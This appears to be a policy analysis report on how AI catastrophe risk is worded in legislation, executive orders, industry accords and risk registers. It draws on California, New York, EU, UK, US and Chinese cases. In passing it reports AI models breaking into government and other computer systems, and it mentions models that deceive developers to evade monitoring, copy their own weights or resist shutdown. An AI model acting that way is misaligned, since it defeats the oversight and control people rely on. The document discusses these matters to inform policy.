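The same Congress had a poor record with calmer messages too, so the leaders' inaction is weak evidence that alarming language failed. In 2024, a bipartisan Senate working group recommended at least $32 billion for AI development and safeguards, and little came of it. A bill on children's online safety has repeatedly stalled, even though it addresses a present harm with many identifiable victims. Party control, the election calendar and a general reluctance to regulate technology companies would explain the leaders' inaction whatever words Coxon had chosen.

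The warnings also followed a real hacking incident, so even the rank-and-file response may owe less to Coxon's words than it seems. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation that week into the hack itself. Barrett (2026) attended a meeting in suburban New Jersey where residents questioned their representative about self-improving machines taking over the world. *Making Sense of AI Dread?* traces their mood to the hack as well as to the predictions.

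### Objections to the words and to the speakers

By late October many officials had lost patience with the AI companies. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) summed up what lawmakers and White House advisers were telling them as "shut up" and build the products safely. Most of the critics' complaints were not about talk of extinction, so this reaction does not prove that such talk backfires.

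| Critic | Complaint | Would milder wording answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Bernie Moreno, Republican | Anthropic's Dario Amodei makes "panic-inducing" comments | Probably |
| The ranking member quoted in September | Extreme predictions damage a speaker's credibility | Perhaps, but this lawmaker also thinks Coxon is wrong |
| Senator John Curtis, Republican | The industry is out of touch and sells AI badly | Partly |
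| Representative Ro Khanna, Democrat | Nobody should trust billionaires to keep people safe | No |
| Senator Chris Murphy, Democrat | AI companies are too close to Trump and spend money on politics | No |
| Trump administration officials | Anthropic was slow to disclose safety incidents | No |

The officials' grievance was about incidents in which Anthropic's models affected government websites. Amodei did not mention the incidents when he met Trump in late September at the gathering that produced a voluntary safety accord. Anthropic says it briefed the White House and the affected agencies after completing its reviews. Either way, the dispute was about incident reporting, which is already an administrative subject, so better wording would not have settled it.

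Anthropic's attempt at legal precision also went badly. Its draft bill drew a backlash for defining a catastrophic incident as one that causes at least 50 deaths. A company trying to avoid sounding apocalyptic can still offend people by specifying a number of deaths.

People who heard these warnings cared a great deal about who gave them. Coxon and Hubinger made nearly the same claim in the same week. Coxon had given up equity to make it, while Hubinger still worked for a company weeks away from a stock market listing, and many people took Hubinger's post for either a blunder or fear marketing. This fits Zelizer's finding that expertise influenced legislators when it came from their own staff but not from lobbyists. The comparison is imperfect because Hubinger also gave a probability and admitted that there was no plan.

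Critics disagree about the companies' motive. Some parliamentarians told García Martínez that executives exaggerate how powerful AI is in order to attract investment. Dayen (2026) argued in *Will an AI Slowdown Tank the Economy?* that Anthropic and OpenAI have a financial interest in slowing down. Barrett called the executives' apocalyptic talk a misdirection. Any of these could be true of a particular executive, but a listener who can find a motive for every warning cannot learn from any of them. Warnings from people who gain nothing by them, such as retired scientists, avoid most of this suspicion.

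In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) raised a more substantial objection, that mass panic is the worst setting for making sound policy. They asked why Congress did not simply use existing laws, and worried that frightened legislators would let the largest AI companies coordinate with one another, creating a cartel in the name of safety.

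Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, argued that authorities can already charge companies and their chief executives for releasing dangerous or defective products (Wright, 2026, *A Reminder From Lina Khan*). Khan also cited a 1934 Supreme Court ruling against competition that forces rivals to either adopt a practice they feel morally bound to avoid or lose business. On this reading, a company that races ahead recklessly, knowing that its competitors will have to follow, may already be breaking the law.

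This is a good argument for enforcing the law now, and a prosecutor need not believe in extinction to act on it. But it doesn't fully answer the warnings. Prosecutors usually act after a dangerous product has done some damage, which is too late if the damage is irreversible. The competition argument could apply earlier, but a court would have to agree that building a more capable model is the kind of practice the 1934 justices had in mind. Existing laws also don't obviously require anyone to test a model before release.

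### The case for plain speech and the case for restraint

Nate Soares makes the fullest argument for bluntness in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He contends that listeners pick up on a speaker's embarrassment, so if campaigners act as though it is shameful to believe that AI could kill everyone, officials will treat the belief as shameful. He recalls a dinner at which guests offered an elected official timid examples of AI danger, such as AI helping Iran with nuclear material. The official replied, "My worries are much bigger than that", and described superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

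Soares also points to the responses to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* before its publication. Of seven national security professionals asked for an endorsement, five gave strong praise, one gave qualified praise and one had no time. But most elected officials declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who praised the book privately had been willing to endorse it publicly. For a campaigner who needs sponsors, public support from legislators matters more than praise from national security professionals.

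SB 1047 was a California bill that would, roughly, have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. They did not do so, and the legislature weakened the bill before the governor vetoed it. One drafter concluded that a slightly milder bill might have survived. Soares concluded that politicians had mistaken the bill for ordinary regulation of an ordinary industry, because nobody who expected everyone to die would ask for annual reports. Soares admits that the episode does not favor either view.

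The point about annual reports suggests that a modest request can make a grave warning seem insincere. This probably happens only when the audience has not yet accepted that the danger is real, as was the case with most California legislators. Nuclear operators also file routine reports, and nobody concludes from this that a meltdown would be harmless.

Plain words also have a practical advantage. In ControlAI's work, García Martínez found that parliamentarians will not speak publicly about an issue unless they can explain it themselves, so a pitch has to be easy to repeat. An MP could easily repeat "AI is grown, not built" on the radio, but would immediately have to explain what "irrecoverable control failure" means.

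The best evidence for using sober language is the ranking member's remark and García Martínez's own advice not to open with a bare claim of extinction. Moreno's letter also shows that alarming talk can irritate a senator enough to complain in writing. Numerical estimates can be misunderstood too. As Axios observed, a researcher may use "10 percent" to express deep uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but most people hear what they would hear if Boeing's head of safety gave the same odds for its next aircraft. The public's interpretation may be more sensible, but a speaker who did not intend it will look evasive when explaining.

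Commenters on Soares's essay also worried that people who often hear appeals about a tiny chance of an enormous disaster learn to ignore them. Soares agrees that such appeals do harm and blames campaigners who understate their real estimates. A cautious memo about "tail risks" could therefore provoke the scepticism its author hoped to avoid. Another commenter warned that speakers annoy people when they treat a contentious belief as obvious, which is a reason to acknowledge a senator's doubts while stating the belief plainly.

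Soares does not dispute this, because by courage he means the content of a message, not its tone. He requires speakers to name the real problem as they see it. An administrative note can meet that standard, for example if the writer believes the risk is 1 percent and includes "total loss of human life" in the middle of a sentence about control failures.

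## What have governments adopted once AI catastrophe was put into legal and technical terms?

The drafters of SB 1047 rejected Nate Soares's advice to be explicit about extinction, but Governor Gavin Newsom still vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, a bill about the same danger by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. Although the state, sponsor and governor were the same, comparing the two bills doesn't isolate the effect of how the risk was described, because Wiener changed much more than the description.

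### Two bills in California

Both bills define a catastrophe by its size and its cause, and both place duties on the developers of the largest models.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Term | Critical harm | Catastrophic risk |
| Size | Mass casualties, or in some cases at least $500 million of damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident |
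| Causes | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; crimes by a model under limited human oversight; harms of similar gravity | Expert-level help with such weapons; cyberattacks or serious crimes by a model without meaningful oversight; a model evading control |
| Main duties | Keep a safety protocol and a means of full shutdown; release nothing that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report on each new model |
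| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Largest penalty | 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, 30 percent for later violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 53, which became law, uses more alarming vocabulary than the vetoed SB 1047. Supporters of administrative language would expect the opposite. SB 53 refers to "catastrophic risk" where SB 1047 referred to "critical harm", and only SB 53 lists a model's escape from its developer's control as a cause of catastrophe. It also requires companies to report a model that deceives them to get around their monitoring, if this happens outside a test and makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

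SB 53 imposes much weaker duties than SB 1047 would have. The strongest provision of SB 1047 was a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, which Soares leaves out when summarizing the bill as a demand for annual reports. If the computing for a model cost $1 billion, the penalty for a first violation that caused serious harm could have reached $100 million under SB 1047, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

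In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, regardless of how people used them. He argued that this might give the public a false sense of security while smaller models became just as dangerous. He also wanted rules based on evidence of what AI systems can do.

Newsom's first objection, that SB 1047 selected models by size, can't fully explain his veto, because SB 53, which he later signed, does the same. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in SB 1047, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Twelve days before the veto, at Salesforce's annual conference, Newsom had contrasted AI's demonstrable risks with its hypothetical ones and worried about a chilling effect on the industry.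 His remarks suggest that he was somewhat impatient with remote scenarios and also worried about the economy. Milder wording might have eased the impatience, but easing the economic worry would have required milder duties.

The source of the expertise also changed. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and their June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Wiener rebuilt SB 53 around those recommendations, so the governor received a bill that followed his own experts' advice. As in Zelizer's experiments, the source of the expertise may have mattered more than its wording. Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 only cautious support, endorsed SB 53.

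Successive drafts of SB 53 offer a cleaner comparison than the two bills do. The July 2025 version required outside audits starting in 2030. The version the legislature passed in September dropped the audits but kept the term "catastrophic risk", evidently because someone thought the audits would lose more votes than the term would.

### New York's rewrite

New York's legislature passed a bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. The bill defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. It barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones.

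Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it to follow California's law more closely. The amendments replaced the term "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk" and lowered the threshold for the number of victims from 100 to more than 50. They also removed the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and reduced the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. New York still kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and added an oversight office inside its financial regulator.

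New York's rewrite made the law's vocabulary more alarming and its duties mostly lighter, as in California. The two cases are hardly independent, though, because New York copied California's definitions and AI companies had lobbied for states to adopt matching rules. The rewrite shows that the word "catastrophic" did not stop a governor who wanted a lighter law.

### Loss of control in European law

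The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses a much drier term, "systemic risk", which financial regulators had long used for dangers that spread from one bank to others. In the Act, it means a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is treated as posing systemic risk unless its developer can show that it doesn't.

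That definition covers machines escaping human control, but a reader could miss this even after careful study. The clearest hint is in the recitals, the explanatory text before the articles, which refer to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, is far plainer. It lists loss of control as one of four risks that companies must always assess, beside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It describes people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and names deception and self-replication among the possible sources. It then turns the danger into a procedure:

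- The company writes a safety framework and decides in advance what level of each risk it will accept.
- It tests the model, with outside evaluators in many cases, and estimates the risk.
- It decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and holds back or restricts the model if not.
- It sends a report to the EU's AI Office before release, and reports serious incidents afterwards.

A company has two days to file a first incident report after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five after a serious cybersecurity breach, ten after a death and fifteen after serious harm to someone's health. A model copying its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to outside computers counts as a cybersecurity breach, so the developer in the first section's invented warning would have had five days to report it.

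Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. But the Act's underlying duties bind all five companies, and following the Code is one way to meet those duties. They took effect in August 2025. The Act's timetable allowed the Commission to enforce them from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

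These obligations are heavier than California's, though their language is much blander, which suggests that bland language doesn't always lead to weak obligations. It doesn't prove that the bland language got them adopted, because European politicians had also heard the blunt version. In September 2023, three months before negotiators agreed on the Act, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen read the extinction statement aloud to the European Parliament.

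### New names for the safety institutes

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, promised that its work would not change, but in the same announcement he changed it at the margins, adding a team on criminal misuse and dropping bias and freedom of speech from its agenda. The institute continued to study the most catastrophic risks, including loss of control over AI. That July it launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. It had no legal power over companies before or after the name change.

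British ministers still use the security language of the new name. In September 2026 a reporter asked Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, about Jacob Coxon's warning. Narayan replied that governments must take such warnings seriously and "harden and build your defenses" (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*). He called testing "good but clearly insufficient". But he was much more focused on cyberattacks, and thought the "logical loops" between models that exceed their instructions and an existential threat were "quite significant and severe". His security vocabulary matches his beliefs, but nothing in the interview suggests that it shaped them.

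The American institute changed more. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre kept its voluntary agreements with AI companies and continued to test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Its new duties included assessing foreign AI systems and resisting foreign regulation of American ones. Its budget was already small, as Congress had set aside only up to $10 million for the institute in 2024.

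Here the name followed a change of policy. The administration had already decided that AI was a contest to win. The Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the text of a December order against a patchwork of state AI laws, reflects the same view and begins by linking American leadership in AI to "national and economic security and dominance". With that view, the administration would have given its testing centre different priorities even if it had kept "safety" in the centre's name.

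### A dramatic name for ordinary software

On 29 September 2026 President Trump applied a dramatic term to everything, the reverse of what campaigners for administrative language recommend.

In an order published as *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), Trump told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'* that "superintelligence" was already a technical term. It usually refers only to the technology that ControlAI wants governments to prohibit. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, traces the new name to a United Nations speech the week before the order, in which Trump argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super"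 and "superior", and about 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes went to "super".

The executive order that renamed AI "Super Intelligence" kept the existing federal definition, which is a machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" towards goals that people set. This includes, for example, a program that recommends films. Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, adds that existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their old wording until someone amends them. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to propose a new definition for Congress, so the scope could still change.

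Nearly all the work the order created was clerical. State Department officials applied the term to emails, speeches and job titles but not to legal language or historical records, DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) reported in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*. At NASA, top officials pressed staff to speed up changes to communications and digital systems, according to Dinner (2026) in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, has a web page called *Super intelligence* (2017). The page dates from 2017, but its title must be newer, and staff last modified the page the day after Trump signed the order. It describes the agency's usual work on research, testing, guidelines and standards.

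Ten weeks later, federal agencies were using the new term inconsistently. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found a State Department page that introduces an initiative on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. When the Department of Energy announced awards to advance Super Intelligence for science, half of the 12 projects it listed from one office had "AI" in their names. Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, the congressman behind the kill-switch bill, promised that Congress would reserve the new term for models that are close to superintelligence.

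Unlike the California bills, the order changed the wording without changing legal duties, which makes it useful for testing the effect of wording. No new safety duty followed from the name. But it was a poor test of existential language because Trump meant the term as praise. He did tell reporters on 4 December that the technology "might be too super" and that people had to be "a little bit careful with that", which is about as close as the renaming has come to a warning.

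The federal rebrand of AI as "super intelligence" will most likely make warnings about catastrophe confusing. In the week that Giella's article appeared, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence. Under the federal glossary's definition, that ban would cover even spam filters. People in the field will understand him, but a newly elected legislator's aide who has seen "Super Intelligence" on a page about grant awards might not. Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, reports that some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate. Nobody seems to have measured whether it makes officials more worried about AI, less worried or just irritated.

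### From losing control to hiring an auditor

On the day he signed the order, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. The signing followed that month's warnings about losing control of AI and the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Meta had also reported a testing incident.

The accord turns all this into "four layers of controls and audits". The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* quotes much of the text. In December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

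| Layer | What the companies accepted in September | Date set in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical threats | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
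| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Oversee the controls and receive the auditors' reports | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The four layers do not mention extinction or loss of control. The nearest phrase is a promise that models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". By December this had softened, and the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* drops "hack" and refers to models that "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". A press officer was probably paraphrasing, but an auditor could read the two versions differently. If a model broke out of a test in a way its company expected but did not intend, the first wording would cover it but the second might not.

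Anthropic had used very different language with investors. Its leaked prospectus for a stock market listing warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Basu (2026) noted in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. A prospectus is a highly bureaucratic document, but investors can sue a company that hides a serious risk, so its lawyers have a strong reason to name the worst case. The accord gave nobody a similar reason. This suggests that what a formal document leaves out depends less on how formal it is than on who can punish the omission.

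The accord's bigger weakness is that nobody has to obey it. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", while Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it "a start". The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), though its text leaves room for legislators to turn the measures into law later. The December dates are voluntary too, and none sets a deadline for auditors to finish.

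On paper, the accord goes further than SB 53 in one respect, because it restores the outside auditor that California's legislators had removed. Some of this was already happening, as Anthropic had announced earlier that month that it was embedding outside evaluators. The accord may have won six signatures quickly because the signatories had begun to do what it calls for and face no penalty for stopping.

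The Trump administration preferred to let AI companies police themselves, and auditors were a convenient way to do that. Trump had dismissed talk of AI's dangers as a hoax, and at the signing the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. So it would be wrong to conclude that administrative wording kept the government from acting more forcefully.

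The accord does not fit neatly into Corry's distinction between threats and risks either. Its contents are pure risk management, but Trump put the task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, who now asks companies when their board committees will meet. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that the vice president and the treasury secretary are also members.

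### Survival and standards in China

In November 2026, Chinese institutions described AI risk in both administrative and catastrophic terms. On 3 November, the country's economic planning agency promised faster legislation and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. That month, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

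The two statements came from a party journal, which tells officials what to take seriously, and a planning agency, which tells them what to draft. Officials who read a standard may well have read the blunt warning too, so one need not replace the other. It also seems unlikely that either the essay or the promise caused the other. Chinese regulators had put loss of control into a technical governance framework in September 2025, more than a year before *Qiushi* discussed human survival so openly. A promise to set standards is also much weaker than a standard, and nobody can yet say what a Chinese company would have to do if its model resisted shutdown.

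### What the lighter duties bought

Every law in this record uses administrative language, but so does the most famous bill that failed. A bill about AI catastrophe has to include definitions and thresholds, whether or not they help it pass, so the success of such bills is almost no evidence that the wording helped. Comparing SB 53 with an extinction warning on X wouldn't isolate the effect of wording, because one is a bill and the other is a social media post.

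In California and New York, politicians accepted a bill once its bans, audits or penalties had been reduced, even though its central term had become more alarming. At the White House, six companies accepted audits that no one can enforce. Lighter duties explain these outcomes better than softer language does. Other explanations are possible, since by 2025 AI had also become more capable and more prominent, and Newsom could cite a report from his own experts.

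Administrative language may still have helped less directly. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suspected that it could secure incident reports but not the strongest controls, and American law so far largely fits that pattern. Yet SB 1047 used the same language for a release ban and a shutdown requirement, and a legislature passed it. European legislators secured binding assessments and large fines using a term borrowed from banking. Administrative language can express strong duties when politicians want them, but it also gives politicians who want weak ones a respectable way to write them, because "external auditor" sounds much the same whether or not anyone must act on the findings.

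The accord leaves room for legislation. The Congress that convenes in January 2027 could copy its four layers word for word and add a penalty, which would better test whether the language affects the response. If the companies that signed in September then objected, the language would be an unlikely reason, because they had already accepted it.

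## Can administrative wording make a catastrophe look less urgent?

The White House's December summary of its accord replaced the word "hack" with the phrase "in unexpected ways" to describe how an AI model accessed a system. An official who reads the new wording might well worry less. Psychologists have tested such substitutions in experiments, but their participants judged wrongdoing, not catastrophes. The evidence that official routines can dull people's sense of danger comes mostly from case histories of nuclear strategists, oil companies and NASA.

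### Milder words for the same act

Walker, Turpin and colleagues (2021), in *Controlling the narrative*, studied how 1,906 people in the United States judged actions described in agreeable or disagreeable terms. People judged an action more favourably when, for example, "enhanced interrogation" replaced "torture". They considered both kinds of description largely truthful, and thought the people who used them more trustworthy and moral than liars. Walker concluded that people can manipulate others in this way "often without correction", according to the University of Waterloo's *The truth about doublespeak*. A reader can't dismiss "control failure" as a lie, because a control failure did occur.

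Other experiments found similar effects. In *Euphemism as a Powerful Framing Device That Influences Moral Judgments*, which had 3,081 participants in total, softer labels made offences such as bribery and fraud seem less severe. In *‘Let's call a spade a spade, not a gardening tool’*, euphemisms made companies' unethical practices more acceptable to readers.

All these participants were judging how badly somebody had behaved. The closest parallel in AI is officials judging a company whose model broke into someone else's computers, and bland wording probably does make them more lenient in that case. No participant rated how soon a government should act on a danger, so we can only infer that people may well feel less urgency about one that seems less severe.

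When Walker and colleagues described the action in more detail, the softening shrank but did not disappear. A writer can therefore keep an official label and reduce its softening effect by adding what happened. On 7 September 2026, Britain's AI minister, Narayan, told Parliament that AI agents had taken "consequential actions beyond what their operators intended" (*Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). On its own, the phrase could describe a minor purchasing error. But Narayan also explained that operators had left the agents to work for hours or days with little supervision, and listed ways in which they had misbehaved. The invented administrative warning in the first section has the same structure, with details after the label "control failure". If these results carry over, an aide who shortens the warning to its label will soften it more than the original writer did.

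### Fluency in the language of nuclear war

Participants in a euphemism experiment read a phrase once, while officials use their vocabulary every day. Carol Cohn observed how daily use affected her. In *Slick 'Ems, Glick 'Ems, Christmas Trees, and Cookie Cutters*, she recalls being one of 48 college teachers at a workshop on nuclear weapons and strategy in the summer of 1984. She then spent a year among the strategists.

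Cohn (1987), in *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals*, describes a vocabulary in which dead civilians were "collateral damage" and an attack on cities was a "countervalue" strike. As she became fluent, she found that she could discuss nuclear war without picturing its victims, and that she enjoyed it. Because their concepts dealt mainly with weapons, the strategists could easily discuss how many missiles would survive a first strike, but had much more trouble discussing the people. When Cohn used ordinary words such as "peace", they took her for a naive outsider. She called the language "technostrategic" and argued that it played a central role in allowing defence intellectuals "to think and act as they do".

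This mechanism differs from euphemism. People adopt a vocabulary so that experts will take them seriously, then find it has no words for what first worried them. Something similar could happen to an official who learns to talk about capability thresholds. She may become very good at asking whether a model has crossed one and stop asking what would happen to everybody if it had.

Cohn's account is one observer's testimony, without a comparison group, about people who had chosen to study nuclear war professionally. It is still discussed, and Larkin (2025) revisits it in *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals—Revisited* in light of what Larkin calls a new nuclear age. But the governments that employed these strategists spent enormous sums on nuclear weapons, so the language hardly made nuclear war a low priority for them. The officers whose briefing on the nuclear war plan sobered Ronald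 Reagan presumably used this language too. Cohn's evidence supports a narrower claim, that technical language leads experts to focus on the parts of a catastrophe that their tools can handle.

### Two catastrophes in one cell

Governments often compare dangers with a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. Britain publishes one in its National Risk Register. Departments "own" the risks and score each from 1 to 5 on both axes. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) gives the bands for likelihood and, among other kinds of harm, for deaths:

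| Score | Chance within the assessment period | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2 percent | 1–8 |
| 2 | 0.2–1 percent | 9–40 |
| 3 | 1–5 percent | 41–200 |
| 4 | 5–25 percent | 201–1,000 |
| 5 | Above 25 percent | More than 1,000 |

The bands seem unchanged in the July 2026 edition, since Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports the same ceiling of 200 deaths for a "moderate" risk.

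The top band for deaths has no upper limit, a feature it shares with California's legal threshold of more than 50 victims. Consider a 1 percent chance of an accident that kills 2,000 people and a 1 percent chance of an event that kills all 8 billion. The expected number of deaths is the probability multiplied by the number who would die:

0.01 × 2,000 = 20

0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000

The second risk is four million times as large, yet both score 5 for deaths. A likelihood of one percent lies on the border between scores 2 and 3, but officials should give both risks the same score, so the two can share a cell in the matrix. Louis Anthony Cox called this general problem range compression in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008).

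In Britain's risk register, an accident that killed 2,000 people but disrupted little else might get a lower overall score than human extinction, because officials also score other kinds of harm, such as economic damage and the loss of essential services. They focus on domestic impacts, so they would count extinction mainly as the loss of roughly 70 million people in Britain. But extinction could score no higher than 5, which the register already gives to a pandemic, a national power cut and a failure of the water supply.

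Shorter assessment periods lower the probability further. The invented warning gave a 1 percent chance over ten years, but officials assess accidents over five years and malicious attacks over two. If the risk is spread evenly, the chance is about 0.5 percent over five years and 0.2 percent over two. Both figures would be lower if the danger grows as systems improve. An AI system that resists its operators is not clearly an accident or an attack, so officials would have to decide which period applied before they could score the risk.

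### How the British register treats AI

Officials have not put a loss of control over AI on the published matrix. They score each risk by its "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version after discounting highly unlikely variations. If a forecaster gives extinction a 1 percent chance, this rule might remove the part of the forecast that mattered most.

Officials also class AI as a chronic risk, meaning a continuous, long-term challenge, and leave chronic risks off the matrix. An internal guide to the risk assessment, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), gives modern slavery and child sexual abuse as possible examples of chronic risks, because their harm accumulates instead of occurring in discrete events. That description fits biased algorithms and gradual job losses well enough, but it is a poor fit for a system that escapes its developer's control over a weekend.

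The UK government assesses chronic risks in a separate document, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*. Its entry on AI covers bias, fraud, disinformation, unemployment, cyberattacks and an arms race between countries, and links AI to the design of biological weapons. The entry notes that advances may outpace safety measures, but does not mention loss of control or extinction.

In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied for the Cabinet Office that the technology department's own AI risk register already did. The department was therefore tracking the danger in a document that the public matrix does not reflect. The new edition, published that July, still classed AI as a chronic risk. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the departments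 that own acute risks must now show how AI and other chronic risks make them worse. This should cover a cyberattack that AI makes faster, but could miss an emergency caused by an AI system itself.

The register's approach is defensible because it is written mainly for people who plan the response to emergencies, and nobody can plan a response to the death of everyone. Extinction has to be prevented, which is other officials' work. But a minister could mistake a list written for emergency planners for a complete account of what could go wrong. The published register is also the external version of a classified assessment, and officials leave some sensitive risks out of it.

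### A remote chance

Officials often replace a percentage with a phrase, which can hide large differences in probability. In the British government's probability yardstick, "remote chance" covers everything from 0 to 5 percent. A 1-in-100 chance of extinction and a 1-in-100,000 chance would both be described as "remote", although the first is a thousand times as likely.

Readers also misinterpret probability phrases. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assigns a numerical range to each phrase it uses. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), David Budescu and colleagues found that readers in 24 countries took these phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50 percent than the panel intended. For example, the panel uses "very unlikely" for chances below 10 percent, but readers typically took it to mean something higher. Printing the numbers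 beside the words brought readers closer to the intended meaning.

For a tail risk, this error makes the danger seem greater. Someone who reads "very unlikely" might imagine a 15 percent chance of disaster when the author meant 1 percent. Vague official phrases therefore do not always calm people, and a campaigner who replaces them with a small numerical estimate could lower concern. The security officials who hesitated when given numbers were judging much more likely events.

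The wording of a probability can also focus attention on either an event happening or it not happening. Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun found in 1999 that people were much more willing to recommend a medical treatment if there was "some possibility" that it would help than if its success was "quite uncertain", even though they gave the two phrases similar probabilities. By analogy, readers would focus on the deaths if told "there is a small chance that everyone dies" and on survival if told "it is very unlikely that everyone dies". Either sentence could appear in an administrative memo, so a writer can avoid some of the false comfort while keeping the administrative style.

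### What readers lose when the word "extinction" goes

If an official changes "could kill everyone" to "could cause mass casualties", whether readers lose much depends on how they think about extinction. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked British participants to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, and one that kills 100 percent. Nearly everyone can see that the last is worst, but it is harder to say whether the step from 80 to 100 percent is worse than the step from nobody to 80 percent. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who devised the original version of this puzzle, thought the final step was much worse because survivors could rebuild, while extinction would end humanity's future.

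Only 23 percent of participants who had ranked the outcomes in the expected order thought the final step was the greater one. The figure was 50 percent in another group, which read the same outcomes with a short reminder to consider the long term. The reminder explained that humanity could recover from a partial catastrophe and go on to a long future, but could not recover from extinction. In a third group, which was told that the future would be better than today in every conceivable way, the figure was 77 percent.

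| | Plain description | Reminder of the long-term future | Wonderful future |
|---|---|---|---|
| British participants | 23% | 50% | 77% |
| American participants | 19% | 39% | 67% |

This experimental evidence comes closer to a test of wording than most, because the reminder changed neither the catastrophe nor the number of deaths. But the reminder added an argument as well as emphasis. The participants were also members of the public judging how bad an outcome would be, not officials deciding how quickly to prevent it.

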